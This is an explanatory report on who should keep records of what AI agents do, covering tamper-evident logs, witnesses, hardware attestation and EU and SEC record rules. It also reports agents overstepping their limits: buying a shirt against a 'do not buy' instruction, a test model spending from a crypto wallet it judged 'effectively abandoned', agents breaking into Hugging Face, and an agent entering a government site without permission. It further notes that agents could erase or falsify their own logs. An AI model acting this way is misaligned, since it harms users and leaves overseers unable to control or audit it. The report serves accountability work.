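# Who should hold the evidence of what an AI agent did

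## What records an agent leaves and who has them today

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or payments with little step-by-step human approval. People and companies now use agents to shop, book travel, pay bills and update records. Each action leaves traces in several computer systems, and these are often the only evidence when someone later disputes what the agent did. The companies involved in the action now keep these traces, and they usually have a financial or reputational stake in the dispute. It is unsettled whether someone else should keep them.

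Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a case in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and tells it not to buy. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer produces a record of an order placed through the user's account, the company that runs the agent produces the instruction not to buy, and the payment service produces a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set.

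The order went through because of how agents access accounts. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives an access token and presents it with each request. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier, but the token still permits checkout. The retailer receives a valid token and ships the shirt without seeing the instruction "do not buy", which stays in the agent provider's system.

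Luitel's case is slightly oversimplified. A provider that logs its agent's clicks could probably find the checkout in the same session as the instruction, so its logs may link the two. But the retailer and the payment service cannot check that link, and it would embarrass the provider.

### The parties

The *user* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts (some papers say owner or principal). The *operator* deploys and runs the agent; here that is the agent provider. The *counterparty* is the shop, bank, service or other agent that receives the agent's action; here that is the retailer. A *platform* is a company whose systems many operators' agents run on or trade through, such as a model provider, cloud host or marketplace; here that is a payment network.

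Someone also has to judge the record afterwards without having seen the events. This *relying party* may be a court, a regulator, an auditor or an insurer, but in a dispute over a $30 shirt it is more likely the bank that issued the card, which has money at stake itself. The shirt dispute has no *custodian*, meaning a party that keeps records of an agent's actions and has no stake in those actions.

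One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is an operator when it runs its own ChatGPT agent and a platform when another firm builds an agent on its models. A user who runs an agent at home is also an operator.

### Four records of one purchase

The first record is the user's instruction, which the operator stores and both can read. In consumer products the user can also delete it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat normally stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless security or legal obligations require keeping it, and support staff cannot restore it. Deleting old chats can therefore erase a user's only proof of having written "do not buy". It also lets a user who asked for the shirt and regrets it remove the instruction that would defeat their complaint.

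Who controls the record of the instruction depends on the product. In a statement about the New York Times's demands for its data, OpenAI says that administrators set how long enterprise workspaces keep data. Companies whose software uses OpenAI's models through its API decide which records to keep. OpenAI deletes API inputs and outputs from its own logs after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. A cardholder who reads statements once a month may well notice the charge for the shirt after OpenAI has deleted its copy.

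An early discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would have required agents to keep real-time records of what they do for a user and hand them over on request, except for any that the user had told the agent to delete. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the introduced version also requires auditable records but does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

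The action log records the pages the agent opened, the tools it called and the buttons it pressed between the instruction and the purchase. The operator's software writes this log. The operator can read all of it and, unless a law or contract forbids it, delete it whenever it chooses. The user normally sees only the part that the interface displays. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for handling harm by agents under tort law, treats such a log as the main evidence in court. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent for help with networking at Davos, and the agent commits the user to paying for a sponsorship. The court examines the instruction, the negotiation, the approvals and the interface warnings to decide whether the user had a real chance to check the commitment before the agent made it.

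That works only with a full log, and operators leave gaps for decent reasons. When ChatGPT's agent reaches a login page, it hands the browser over to the user. OpenAI captures no screenshots while the user is in control, which helps protect passwords but also means no screenshot will show whether the user pressed "buy" during that time.

The retailer makes the order record, which typically covers the account, the item, the price and the time. It keeps the record on its own retention schedule and sends the user a confirmation. Luitel points out that the retailer may recognise the company behind the agent but not be able to tell which agent placed the order. Newer payment protocols add signatures. Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns the user's authorisation and the cart into cryptographically signed files, and the merchant signs the checkout it offers. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study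 of merchants' readiness for agent customers, rates these files as strong evidence of the facts they record. The files do not show that the cart matched what the person asked for, and they exist only where a merchant has adopted the protocol.

The payment service holds the record of the charge. The cardholder and the retailer can each see part of it, and neither can delete it. PayPal says it reviews outcomes, such as whether the account holder authorised a payment and whether the item arrived, and does not assess an AI's intent or behaviour. Who bears a loss depends on this limited evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that in the United States, the card issuer usually reimburses the customer for an unauthorised card payment, then may pass the loss on to the merchant unless the merchant can show proper authorisation and authentication. To show this for the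 shirt, the merchant would need the instruction, which the operator holds.

The user also has an interest. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that a customer who merely dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to misrepresent the complaint as one about goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed.

### Making, keeping, vouching, inspecting

Arguments about who should "have the logs" tend to confuse four jobs. Making a record means writing down the action as it happens. Keeping it, or *custody*, means controlling whether it survives. Vouching for it means stating under one's own name that it is true or complete, ideally with some penalty if that turns out to be false. Inspecting it means reading it later and reaching a judgement.

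Only the first of these has to happen close to the action, because a party can't record a tool call it didn't see. The rest can happen elsewhere, and sometimes already does. A card issuer inspects a merchant's evidence but produces none of it. A retailer that signs a checkout vouches for the price, but signing doesn't preserve the file. The draft AI AGENT Act would let the Federal Trade Commission recognise certification bodies that assess agents against a published standard. These bodies would vouch for an agent's general conduct and might never hold a record of any purchase.

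Moving one job to a new party does not move the others. If a neutral company took custody of every operator's logs, the operators would still make the records. The company could safely keep whatever they chose to send, but it could not ensure *completeness*, meaning that a record contains every action that should be in it. Much of the disagreement over custody is about how much each alternative holder could do about incomplete records.

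### Agents that meet as strangers

In an *agent economy*, agents trade and provide services on behalf of people and companies, and deal with each other. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* describes a very small one that Anthropic built, called Project Deal. Agents represented 69 employees in an internal marketplace and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought the snowboard that the employee already owned. Anyone who wanted to know why only had to ask Anthropic, because it had set up the marketplace, supplied the agents and employed the people on both sides.

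Logging within one firm is technically hard but politically simple, because a single administrator can set the format, identifiers and retention period, and can order staff to produce the logs. Nobody has that authority across firms. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) expect shared systems for agents to spread more slowly between organisations than within them, partly because different actors may choose incompatible protocols.

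*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) works through a payment of this kind. Alice, a bank's payments agent, and Bob, the treasury agent of one of the bank's corporate customers, exchange a payment instruction and settle it between themselves using API keys and OAuth tokens. Those credentials establish that each agent may connect to the other's systems and what it may technically do there. The limits on Alice's authority, the delegation behind Bob's instructions and the credit agreement between the two companies are on paper and in separate systems, where neither agent can read them during the payment. If one side later disputes the payment, neither company has a record that ties the act to the agent that performed it and the authority it acted under, whereas in the shirt dispute the instruction "do not buy" was at least written down somewhere.

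When more agents and services are involved, the evidence is spread across more parties. In an example from *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent buys market data from a second agent, has a third analyse a transaction, pays another service for execution and leaves the audit trail with yet another. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposal for an identity system, identifies the chain of authority as the weak point, which current identity systems cannot trace from a person through an agent to the tools and services the agent uses.

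An honest operator can still hold an unreliable log if the agent has tampered with it. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets among people rest on legal identity and registration, and that agents have no equivalent yet. They add that without sturdy record-keeping, agents might be able to erase or falsify their own records.

Standards work has started with the easier setting, agents operating inside organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft concept paper on agent identity and permission in February 2026. Its proposed first effort covers these agents and, as Luitel notes, leaves out those that arrive from untrusted outside sources. For now, companies are negotiating liability for unwanted agent purchases one by one, with no standard to go by, according to one person quoted by Fortune (2026).

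### What a verdict needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Auditable Agents* what a complete set of records would have to contain before an auditor could defend a conclusion drawn from it. In their running example, an office agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email for an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have.

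An auditor first has to establish what happened. A log can list every action an agent took without enough detail to reconstruct any of them. For example, it may record that the agent queried a database but omit the query and the data returned.

What happened before an action matters just as much. The agent may have tried to send a different email, run into a policy check, reworded the message and got a person's approval on the second attempt. A log containing only the final email doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules throughout or worked around one.

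The auditor then needs to know what the rule was, whether the agent broke it, and who was responsible. Finding who was responsible can mean tracing a task through several agents and tools. If one agent hands a task to another, which picks an outside tool that calls a service, the log may name only the agent that made the last call. The auditor also has to be able to trust the record, since someone may have quietly edited it.

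Applied to the shirt, the five conditions come out unevenly:

| The auditor's question | Nian and colleagues' term | Evidence in the shirt dispute | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The order and the charge | Retailer and payment service |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Searches, retries and approvals before checkout | Operator |
| Did it break a rule? | Policy checkability | "Do not buy", tied to this order | Nobody, unless the operator logged the order |
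| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The chain from user to agent to checkout | Operator and retailer, in pieces |
| Can anyone trust the record? | Evidence integrity | Protection against later edits | Each holder, for its own part |

Nian and colleagues prove a small result about the third row. An auditor who checks a rule against a record can reach one of three conclusions: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. Let F be the set of fields the rule requires, and let R be the set of fields the record preserves across all the steps that could bear on the rule. The auditor can decide the rule only if F ⊆ R, that is, if every required field is preserved for at least one of those steps. If even one required field is missing from all of them, the rule is undecidable, no matter how many events the log contains.

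In the shirt example, the agent may buy only if the user's instruction for that task allows buying. Checking this rule requires three fields: the purchase, the instruction, and the task to which the purchase belonged. The retailer can supply the purchase, and the operator can supply the instruction. If no record contains the task, the rule stays undecidable, even with more logs of the shirts the agent looked at. Luitel proposes supplying the missing field through a task reference shared between the companies.

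Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It still matters for custody, because whoever designs the log format determines, before any dispute, which rules anyone will be able to check. Handing the file to a more trustworthy keeper afterwards cannot restore a field that the format left out.

The result also covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "no purchase without approval". Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Adding fields to the record would not settle what the user meant by "good". The five conditions are still an untested framework, since Nian and colleagues have not yet run a complete audit on a deployed system. They list as an open problem how several parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict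 without any one of them holding the full record.

### Five questions for any holder

Somebody has to hold the pieces in the meantime. Five questions separate the candidates.

1. Can the holder alter the record? An operator with ordinary access to its own database can change an entry after the complaint arrives. Tamper-evident records, which allow others to detect a later change, narrow this worry.

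2. Can the holder withhold it? A party that cannot change a line may still be able to delete the file, refuse to produce it or produce half of it. The user who clears a chat history has this power, and so does the operator.

3. Who can read it? A shopping agent's full log amounts to a diary of a household, and a treasury agent's log would interest any competitor. For the identity of the person behind an agent, Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that discloses it only when the need arises. Someone then has to decide what counts as a need.

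4. Who pays? The party that pays can usually choose the keeper, and a keeper that lives off one customer has a reason to please it. Bargaining power matters here as well. Goodwin expects large merchants to be able to shift some of the risk of agent purchases onto payment platforms by contract, and small ones mostly not to.

5. What happens if the holder fails or closes? Google's protocol, Luitel notes, does not specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone is to retrieve it later. If the shirt agent's operator goes bankrupt before the dispute ends, the instruction may disappear with it, and the charge will still be on the statement.

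## How records are protected against alteration, and what that leaves unproved

If records are tamper-evident, so that anyone can check them for alteration, it may matter little who keeps them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that lets any third party who receives an entry verify it without trusting the operator. The parties to a dispute don't need to have agreed on a neutral intermediary beforehand.

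The shortcut protects records against alteration as long as someone outside the operator's control holds a copy of a few bytes. It doesn't help when the operator never recorded an action, recorded it falsely, or lost the record.

### A chain of three actions

A *hash function* computes a short string, the digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, the usual choice for agent logs, produces a 32-byte digest. The same file always gives the same digest, changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same digest. Someone who kept only the digest can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

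The match has to be exact to the byte, so two programs can store the same order and get different digests because they put its fields in a different sequence, or because one writes the price as 30 and the other as 30.0. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that allows only one way of writing each entry.

A *digital signature* ties a record to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the record to compute the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. The signature doesn't prove that the record is true, and the signer can still sign a different version later.

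A *hash chain* links records in order by including each entry's digest in the next entry. Suppose the operator of the shirt-buying agent logs three actions. The digests here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What the agent did | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for shirts under $30 | none | a41f |
| 2 | Opened the checkout; user approval: none | a41f | 7c02 |
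| 3 | Placed the order | 7c02 | e95b |

After the user complains, someone at the operator changes "approval: none" in entry 2 to "approval: given". Entry 2 now has a different digest, say 13d8. Entry 3 still contains the old digest, 7c02, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

A more patient editor would also put 13d8 into entry 3, which changes that entry's digest from e95b to 5f66, and the chain would fit again. A computer can do this for millions of entries in minutes. Signatures don't help if the operator holds the key, because the operator can sign the new versions too. Only a copy of e95b kept somewhere the editor can't reach would reveal the change.

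Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness when they altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. These edits were careless, since they left the later entries unchanged. When the researchers instead recorded a complete alternative history, the chain caught none of ten attempts. With digests of the original log published outside the system, the verifier caught all ten.

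### Proving one entry out of ten thousand

Checking a single entry against a chain is slow because the checker has to work through every later entry to reach the latest digest. A *Merkle tree* makes this faster. For a log with four entries, A to D, the software hashes each entry, then hashes A's digest together with B's, and C's together with D's. It then hashes those two results together to get the *root*, 32 bytes that depend on all four entries.

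To prove that B is in the log, the keeper hands over B, the digest of A, and the combined digest of C and D. The checker hashes B, combines the result with A's digest and then with the digest for C and D, and compares the outcome with the root. The checker never sees A, C or D.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Thirteen levels hold 2¹³ = 8,192 entries and fourteen hold 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so a log of 10,000 entries needs fourteen. This *inclusion proof* contains one 32-byte digest per level, or 448 bytes in total. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured exactly that size in a logging system for agents that run on people's own computers. A log of a million entries would need 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

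In the shirt dispute, the operator could use such a proof to show the card issuer the one entry about approval without handing over the rest of the log. The root changes whenever the log grows, so the keeper must also provide a *consistency proof*, which is similarly short and shows that the new log only extends the old one. A *transparency log* is an append-only list of records whose contents and order outsiders can check with these proofs. The best-known ones record website certificates.

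Zhang tested the system by bypassing the logging software and changing the third of five events directly in storage. The altered event no longer matched its digest, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root. Zhang's design does not protect against someone with full administrator rights, who could stop the software, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, the user normally has those rights.

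### Outside witnesses

A dishonest keeper can keep two logs without altering either, and show the user the one that omits the approval and the bank the one that includes it. Each log passes every check when examined on its own.

A *witness* is an outside party that countersigns the state of a log, usually by signing its root at regular intervals. The witness sees only the 32-byte root, so it learns nothing about the user's shopping. If the keeper later produces a different version of the log, its root won't match the one the witness signed. Zhang notes that this kind of detection needs at least two verifiers who compare roots, so a user alone with one machine has to publish the root somewhere.

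Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, which serves as a witness. At the fees they assumed, publishing one root per 100 events costs $2.30 for every 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing less often costs less but leaves more time for tampering. If an agent produces one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves 100 seconds in which someone who takes over the machine can change entries without contradicting any published root. An operator could also delay publication on purpose, so someone has to check that the roots arrive on time.

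The services an agent deals with could act as witnesses too. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that holds an agent's keys, signs its requests to outside services and keeps a hash-chained record of them. Each signed request includes the latest digest in the chain. The retailer would receive that digest with the shirt order, and if the operator later rebuilt its log, the retailer's copy would not match the new log. The retailer's stake in the dispute does little harm here, because it only stores 32 bytes that it had no part in choosing. Ganesan has not built the system, so nobody yet knows how well it would run or whether retailers would keep the digests.

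### Hardware attestation

Witnesses protect a record against alteration from the moment they see its root. An operator can still write a false entry before then, chain it, sign it and submit it for witnessing like any other.

*Attestation* narrows this gap by using protected hardware to prove that a record came from known, unmodified software. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program's code as it loads and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can then compare the digest with that of a published version of the recording software. If they match, the program created its own signing key inside the isolated area, and the processor's signature also covers that key, then records signed with the key came from the published software.

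Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, caution that attestation proves which code and settings ran, but not whether the code behaved correctly. It also depends on the chip maker, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from protected areas.

For now, companies can produce the strongest evidence more easily than households can, because they have better access to the necessary hardware. Ganesan expects an agent on an ordinary laptop to keep its keys in a security chip but leave the surrounding software exposed to the machine's administrator. Isolating the agent's code as well requires the kind of processor that cloud companies rent out.

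### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it undetected. They call a record *committed* once it is in a log whose root an outsider has witnessed. In their scheme, the provider is the company that supplies the agent. In the shirt dispute, that company is also the operator.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Tampering that an outsider can detect | Tampering that can still go unnoticed |
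|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None | By the agent, the operator or host, or the provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Edits by the agent | Changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a log with witnessed roots | Changes by any of them after commitment | Fabrication by the provider before commitment |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested hardware | Fabrication before commitment as well | Tampering by someone who has broken the hardware's protection |

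A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. If the instruction "do not buy" is stored in the operator's ordinary database, the conclusion in the shirt case gets grade 1, even if the merchant signed the checkout.

Nian and colleagues also rank the integrity of records from 0 to 3, but by technique: no protection (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) and signed (3). An operator that chains its log and signs it with its own key scores 3. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same log stays at grade 1 until someone outside witnesses it, because the operator can still rebuild the chain and sign it again. Their scale is more useful for custody, since a vendor that advertises "cryptographically signed logs" may still be able to rewrite them.

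Most agent logs are probably at grade 1 or below. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed protected records against silent changes. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

The extra time and storage needed are a poor reason not to protect records. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Closing a batch and signing it for publication took about 30 milliseconds, but a working system could do this in the background. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, chained record. That is far slower than recording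 alone, but still short compared with the one to thirty seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

These figures come from laboratory tests. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events, plus 38 from real coding agents, and Nian and colleagues took their figure from 1,000 consecutive calls. Even if Aegis were ten times slower in real use, a shopper would hardly notice.

A well-designed record also saves its reader time. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check relevant to it. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup in their structured log returned just the correct one.

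### Actions that nobody recorded

If the operator's software had never logged the checkout in the shirt example, entry 3 would directly follow entry 1, the digests would still match, and a witness would countersign the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design. Their verifier can detect a missing batch, but not an event that was never added to a batch.

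Zhang does claim a narrow form of completeness, in which the system guarantees an entry for every action that passes its permission check and stays within the agent's budget. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions. The 15 permitted ones all produced entries and the five forbidden ones produced none, as Zhang intended. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from this log whether an agent tried something forbidden before it found a permitted route. The agent also carries out commands itself and reports the results afterwards, so any command it ran but didn't report would be missing from the log.

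One remedy is to force actions through the recorder. In Ganesan's design, the agent cannot log in to a service without the program that holds its keys, and that program writes a record each time it signs or refuses a request. It also signs a regular heartbeat, so an administrator who switches it off leaves a visible gap. Records of actions that need no login, such as editing a file on the same machine, still depend on reports from the agent's own software. As future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for all tool calls inside attested hardware, which would let outsiders check that the operator hadn't modified it.

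The other remedy is a second account of the same events. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how this would work for agents that reach a database through a gateway. The gateway signs a record of each access, and the database keeps its own counters of activity. A reconciler compares the two over a fixed period and classifies each item as matched, activity without a record, a record without activity, excluded, or undecidable. If the counters have gone backwards, which suggests that someone reset them, the whole period fails the check.

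The comparison can raise false alarms. In one case that Doğru measured, a three-second difference between the two clocks made a recorded access look as if it had bypassed the gateway. A more serious limit is that one company often runs both the gateway and the database, so it can suppress activity in both records.

A party can protect its own log against later changes with help from a witness that doesn't understand the log's contents. But to find out what the log omits, someone has to compare it with an account made by a different party. So even with better hashing, it matters who holds which record.

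### False and partial entries

A tamper-evident log can show that an entry has not been altered, but not that it was true when recorded. When an agent reports to Zhang's system that it ran a command, the system checks that the report includes a correctly formatted digest of the output, but not that the output exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly say that once an attacker controls the machine, nobody should trust their recorder's new entries, although those already published remain safe.

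Taking over an agent may not be hard. Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The scan looked for weaknesses in code; it did not measure the quality of logs or show that anyone had broken in. But an attacker who exploits one of these weaknesses can make an agent do things its user never wanted, and even an unaltered log will attribute those actions to the agent.

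An accurate entry can also mislead if the recorder saw only part of what the entry describes. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification infrastructure provider that was examining its own system. The system had read 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times in total and stored digests of what it found. Hillier excluded 82 addresses because the system might not have read them completely. Of these, 74 had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the system would read. The content from the other eight exceeded that limit once decompressed.

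A digest of such a reading is correct, but it covers only the first eight megabytes. The company could sign it, have it witnessed and produce it in attested hardware, which would earn it grade 3, but a reader would still be wrong to treat it as evidence about the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander sum this up as "integrity is not coverage". The same problem could arise with a long contract if an agent read only the first part and logged a digest that someone later took as proof that it had read everything.

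Hillier also found 298 pages whose digest changed between readings. In 294 of them the number of bytes stayed the same, so a simpler check that compared only lengths would have missed almost every change.

To deal with partial readings, Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the recorder left out and why. They keep this declaration separate from the grade because a complete observation can be tampered with, and an incomplete one can be attested. Whoever makes the declaration can get it wrong or lie, so the reader still depends on the party that made the record. Hillier's figures cover web pages at a single company, so they don't show how often agents' logs are cut short.

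### Lost logs and lost keys

If an operator deletes its entire log, outsiders have no entries left to check. If it had published roots, they can still prove that a log existed, but nobody can reconstruct the entries from a 32-byte root. Deleting only the most recent entries can be harder to detect. Doğru notes that a shortened set of records still passes its own checks, so an outsider needs some independent figure, such as the expected number of entries, to notice the deletion.

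Encryption adds another way to lose the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key and derive all the keys from a master secret. This helps protect privacy because the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. But if the operator loses or destroys the master secret, the contents become unreadable wherever the files are stored. A neutral company that stored the encrypted files would not have custody in any useful sense, because the operator would still decide whether anyone could read them.

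If an operator loses its private signing key, it cannot sign new records, but anyone with the public key can still check the old ones. If someone steals the key, they can sign anything in the operator's name, and only the witnessed roots show which records existed before the theft.

Investigators can recover a little evidence even when the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which part of a finished text. With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test, the researchers removed every agent identifier, and agent-level attribution was only 21.51% to 24.45%. That was better than the other methods they tested, which reached 4.17% at most, but it is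 too low for a court to base a verdict on.

The method works only if someone set it up before the agents started writing and someone keeps the secret keys. It can only identify which agent wrote a piece of text, so it could help establish which of several agents drafted a misleading email, but it can't help when the disputed act is a click on "buy".

### Signatures that have to last for years

Signed records are reliable only if nobody can forge the signature. That is a reasonable assumption for a dispute next month, but records of loans, contracts and large payments may be needed as evidence for years, and the signature scheme could be broken in that time. Someone able to forge signatures could write a new record, backdate it to 2026 and sign it in the operator's name. An operator could also claim that a genuine record was forged, and the signature would no longer be enough to prove otherwise.

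The risk became more concrete on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies have moved the switch of their own systems from a date several years away to the first half of 2027.

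Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the signatures on today's agent logs are among those affected. Aegis uses signatures based on elliptic curves, as does the recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a historic transition, already under way in July, away from elliptic curves and RSA, another long-established method.

New schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, and Green thinks this is about the best time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the industry is still choosing replacements. Still, anyone designing a log that has to last ten years should plan to change its signature scheme at least once.

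Digests give some protection here because hash functions rest on different principles from elliptic-curve and RSA signatures. If several outsiders stored a log's root in 2026, a record forged in 2031 will not match it, even if its signature looks valid. The keeper can also re-sign the old roots with a newer scheme and have an outside party date the new signature, as long as this happens before the old scheme breaks. Re-signing requires someone who still has the records and is paying attention, so an operator that closed in 2028 can't do it, and a user whose records are on an old laptop probably won't.

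## The operator keeps the record

The simplest arrangement is to leave the record with the operator, which already has most of it. Most law assumes this, and the case for it is stronger than the operator's obvious conflict of interest suggests.

The operator sees more of what an agent did than any other party. In the shirt dispute, the retailer saw one order, while the operator had the instruction, the searches and the clicks before the checkout. The operator often has the agent's reasoning too, because many models write out their steps before they act, which developers call a *chain of thought*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a framework for investigating failures, lists chains of thought among the evidence that can help identify a cause.

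On 26 June 2026, a model being tested at OpenAI made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's chain of thought included a question about permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The wallet's owner could at most have seen the money leave. A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to evidence of whether an agent misunderstood a limit or noticed the limit and went ahead, though it does not always show accurately why the model acted.

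An operator can also identify its own agent when nobody else can. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and could describe thousands of individual actions, but Scientific American reported that the company did not know which language model was behind them. OpenAI investigated and found that the agents were its own.

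Operators have reasons to keep the record well, too. Customers and regulators will usually come to the operator first when its agent does damage, and without logs it can't show that the user approved a purchase. In the EU, data protection law requires it to secure personal data, delete what it no longer needs and give people a copy of theirs on request. A second holder would need the same safeguards, and the data could then be stolen from either one. The operator can also act on what it reads, by stopping the agent, searching for similar cases and changing the software.

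### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to keep logs between the *provider* and the *deployer* of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. An operator can be either or both. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes is not a deployer.

Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the deployer supervise it. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, the provider has a good deal of freedom over the format, so a log could comply with Article 12 and still lack the task reference that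 would have settled the shirt dispute.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records they must already maintain under financial law.

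Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", a phrase the Act does not define. Suppose a bank uses a vendor's agent to assess people's loan applications, a use the Act treats as high-risk. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor controls the detailed log and must keep it, while the bank must keep any logs the vendor's software passes to it. If the bank runs the agent on its own machines, the bank has the detailed log and the vendor may have nothing to keep.

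The duty therefore falls on whoever controls the log, and these articles don't oblige anyone to obtain a log that someone else holds. A bank whose contract gives it little access to the logs could comply with Article 26(6) and still have very little to show a rejected applicant. It is also unclear whether a company controls a log that is stored by a cloud host but that the company can download at any time. The sensible reading is that it does, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty by renting storage.

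None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit. They moved it from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that only buys shirts is in neither group, so its operator will have no logging duty under these articles even after those dates.

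### Archives that a broker cannot rewrite

American securities law lets firms keep their own records but aims to stop them from changing those records unnoticed. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, firms that trade securities must keep ledgers and daily records of trades for six years, and order tickets and business communications for three. From 1997, the rule required firms to store electronic copies in a format that nobody, including the firm, could rewrite or erase. Amendments adopted in 2022 let firms instead use a system that records every change and deletion, including when it was made and by whom, and that can reproduce the original.

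The rule used to require a firm that kept its records only in electronic form to name a third party with access to them, and that party had to promise to give regulators the records if the firm did not. The 2022 amendments let one of the firm's own executives make this promise instead.

The rule doesn't exempt orders placed by an AI agent, so a broker's agent would have to leave an order ticket. The rule wouldn't require records of the agent's searches and abandoned attempts unless they counted as business communications. It also can protect only the records that reach the archive. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's securities arm $125 million because the firm had not preserved WhatsApp and private text messages in which staff discussed business.

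### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents presented a harder test in 2026, when the company largely decided for itself what to look for and whom to tell. In June, one of them entered parts of an Australian government website without permission. The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes figures on the national health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, and its task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI built and ran the agent and set its task, so no outside user had a copy of the instruction.

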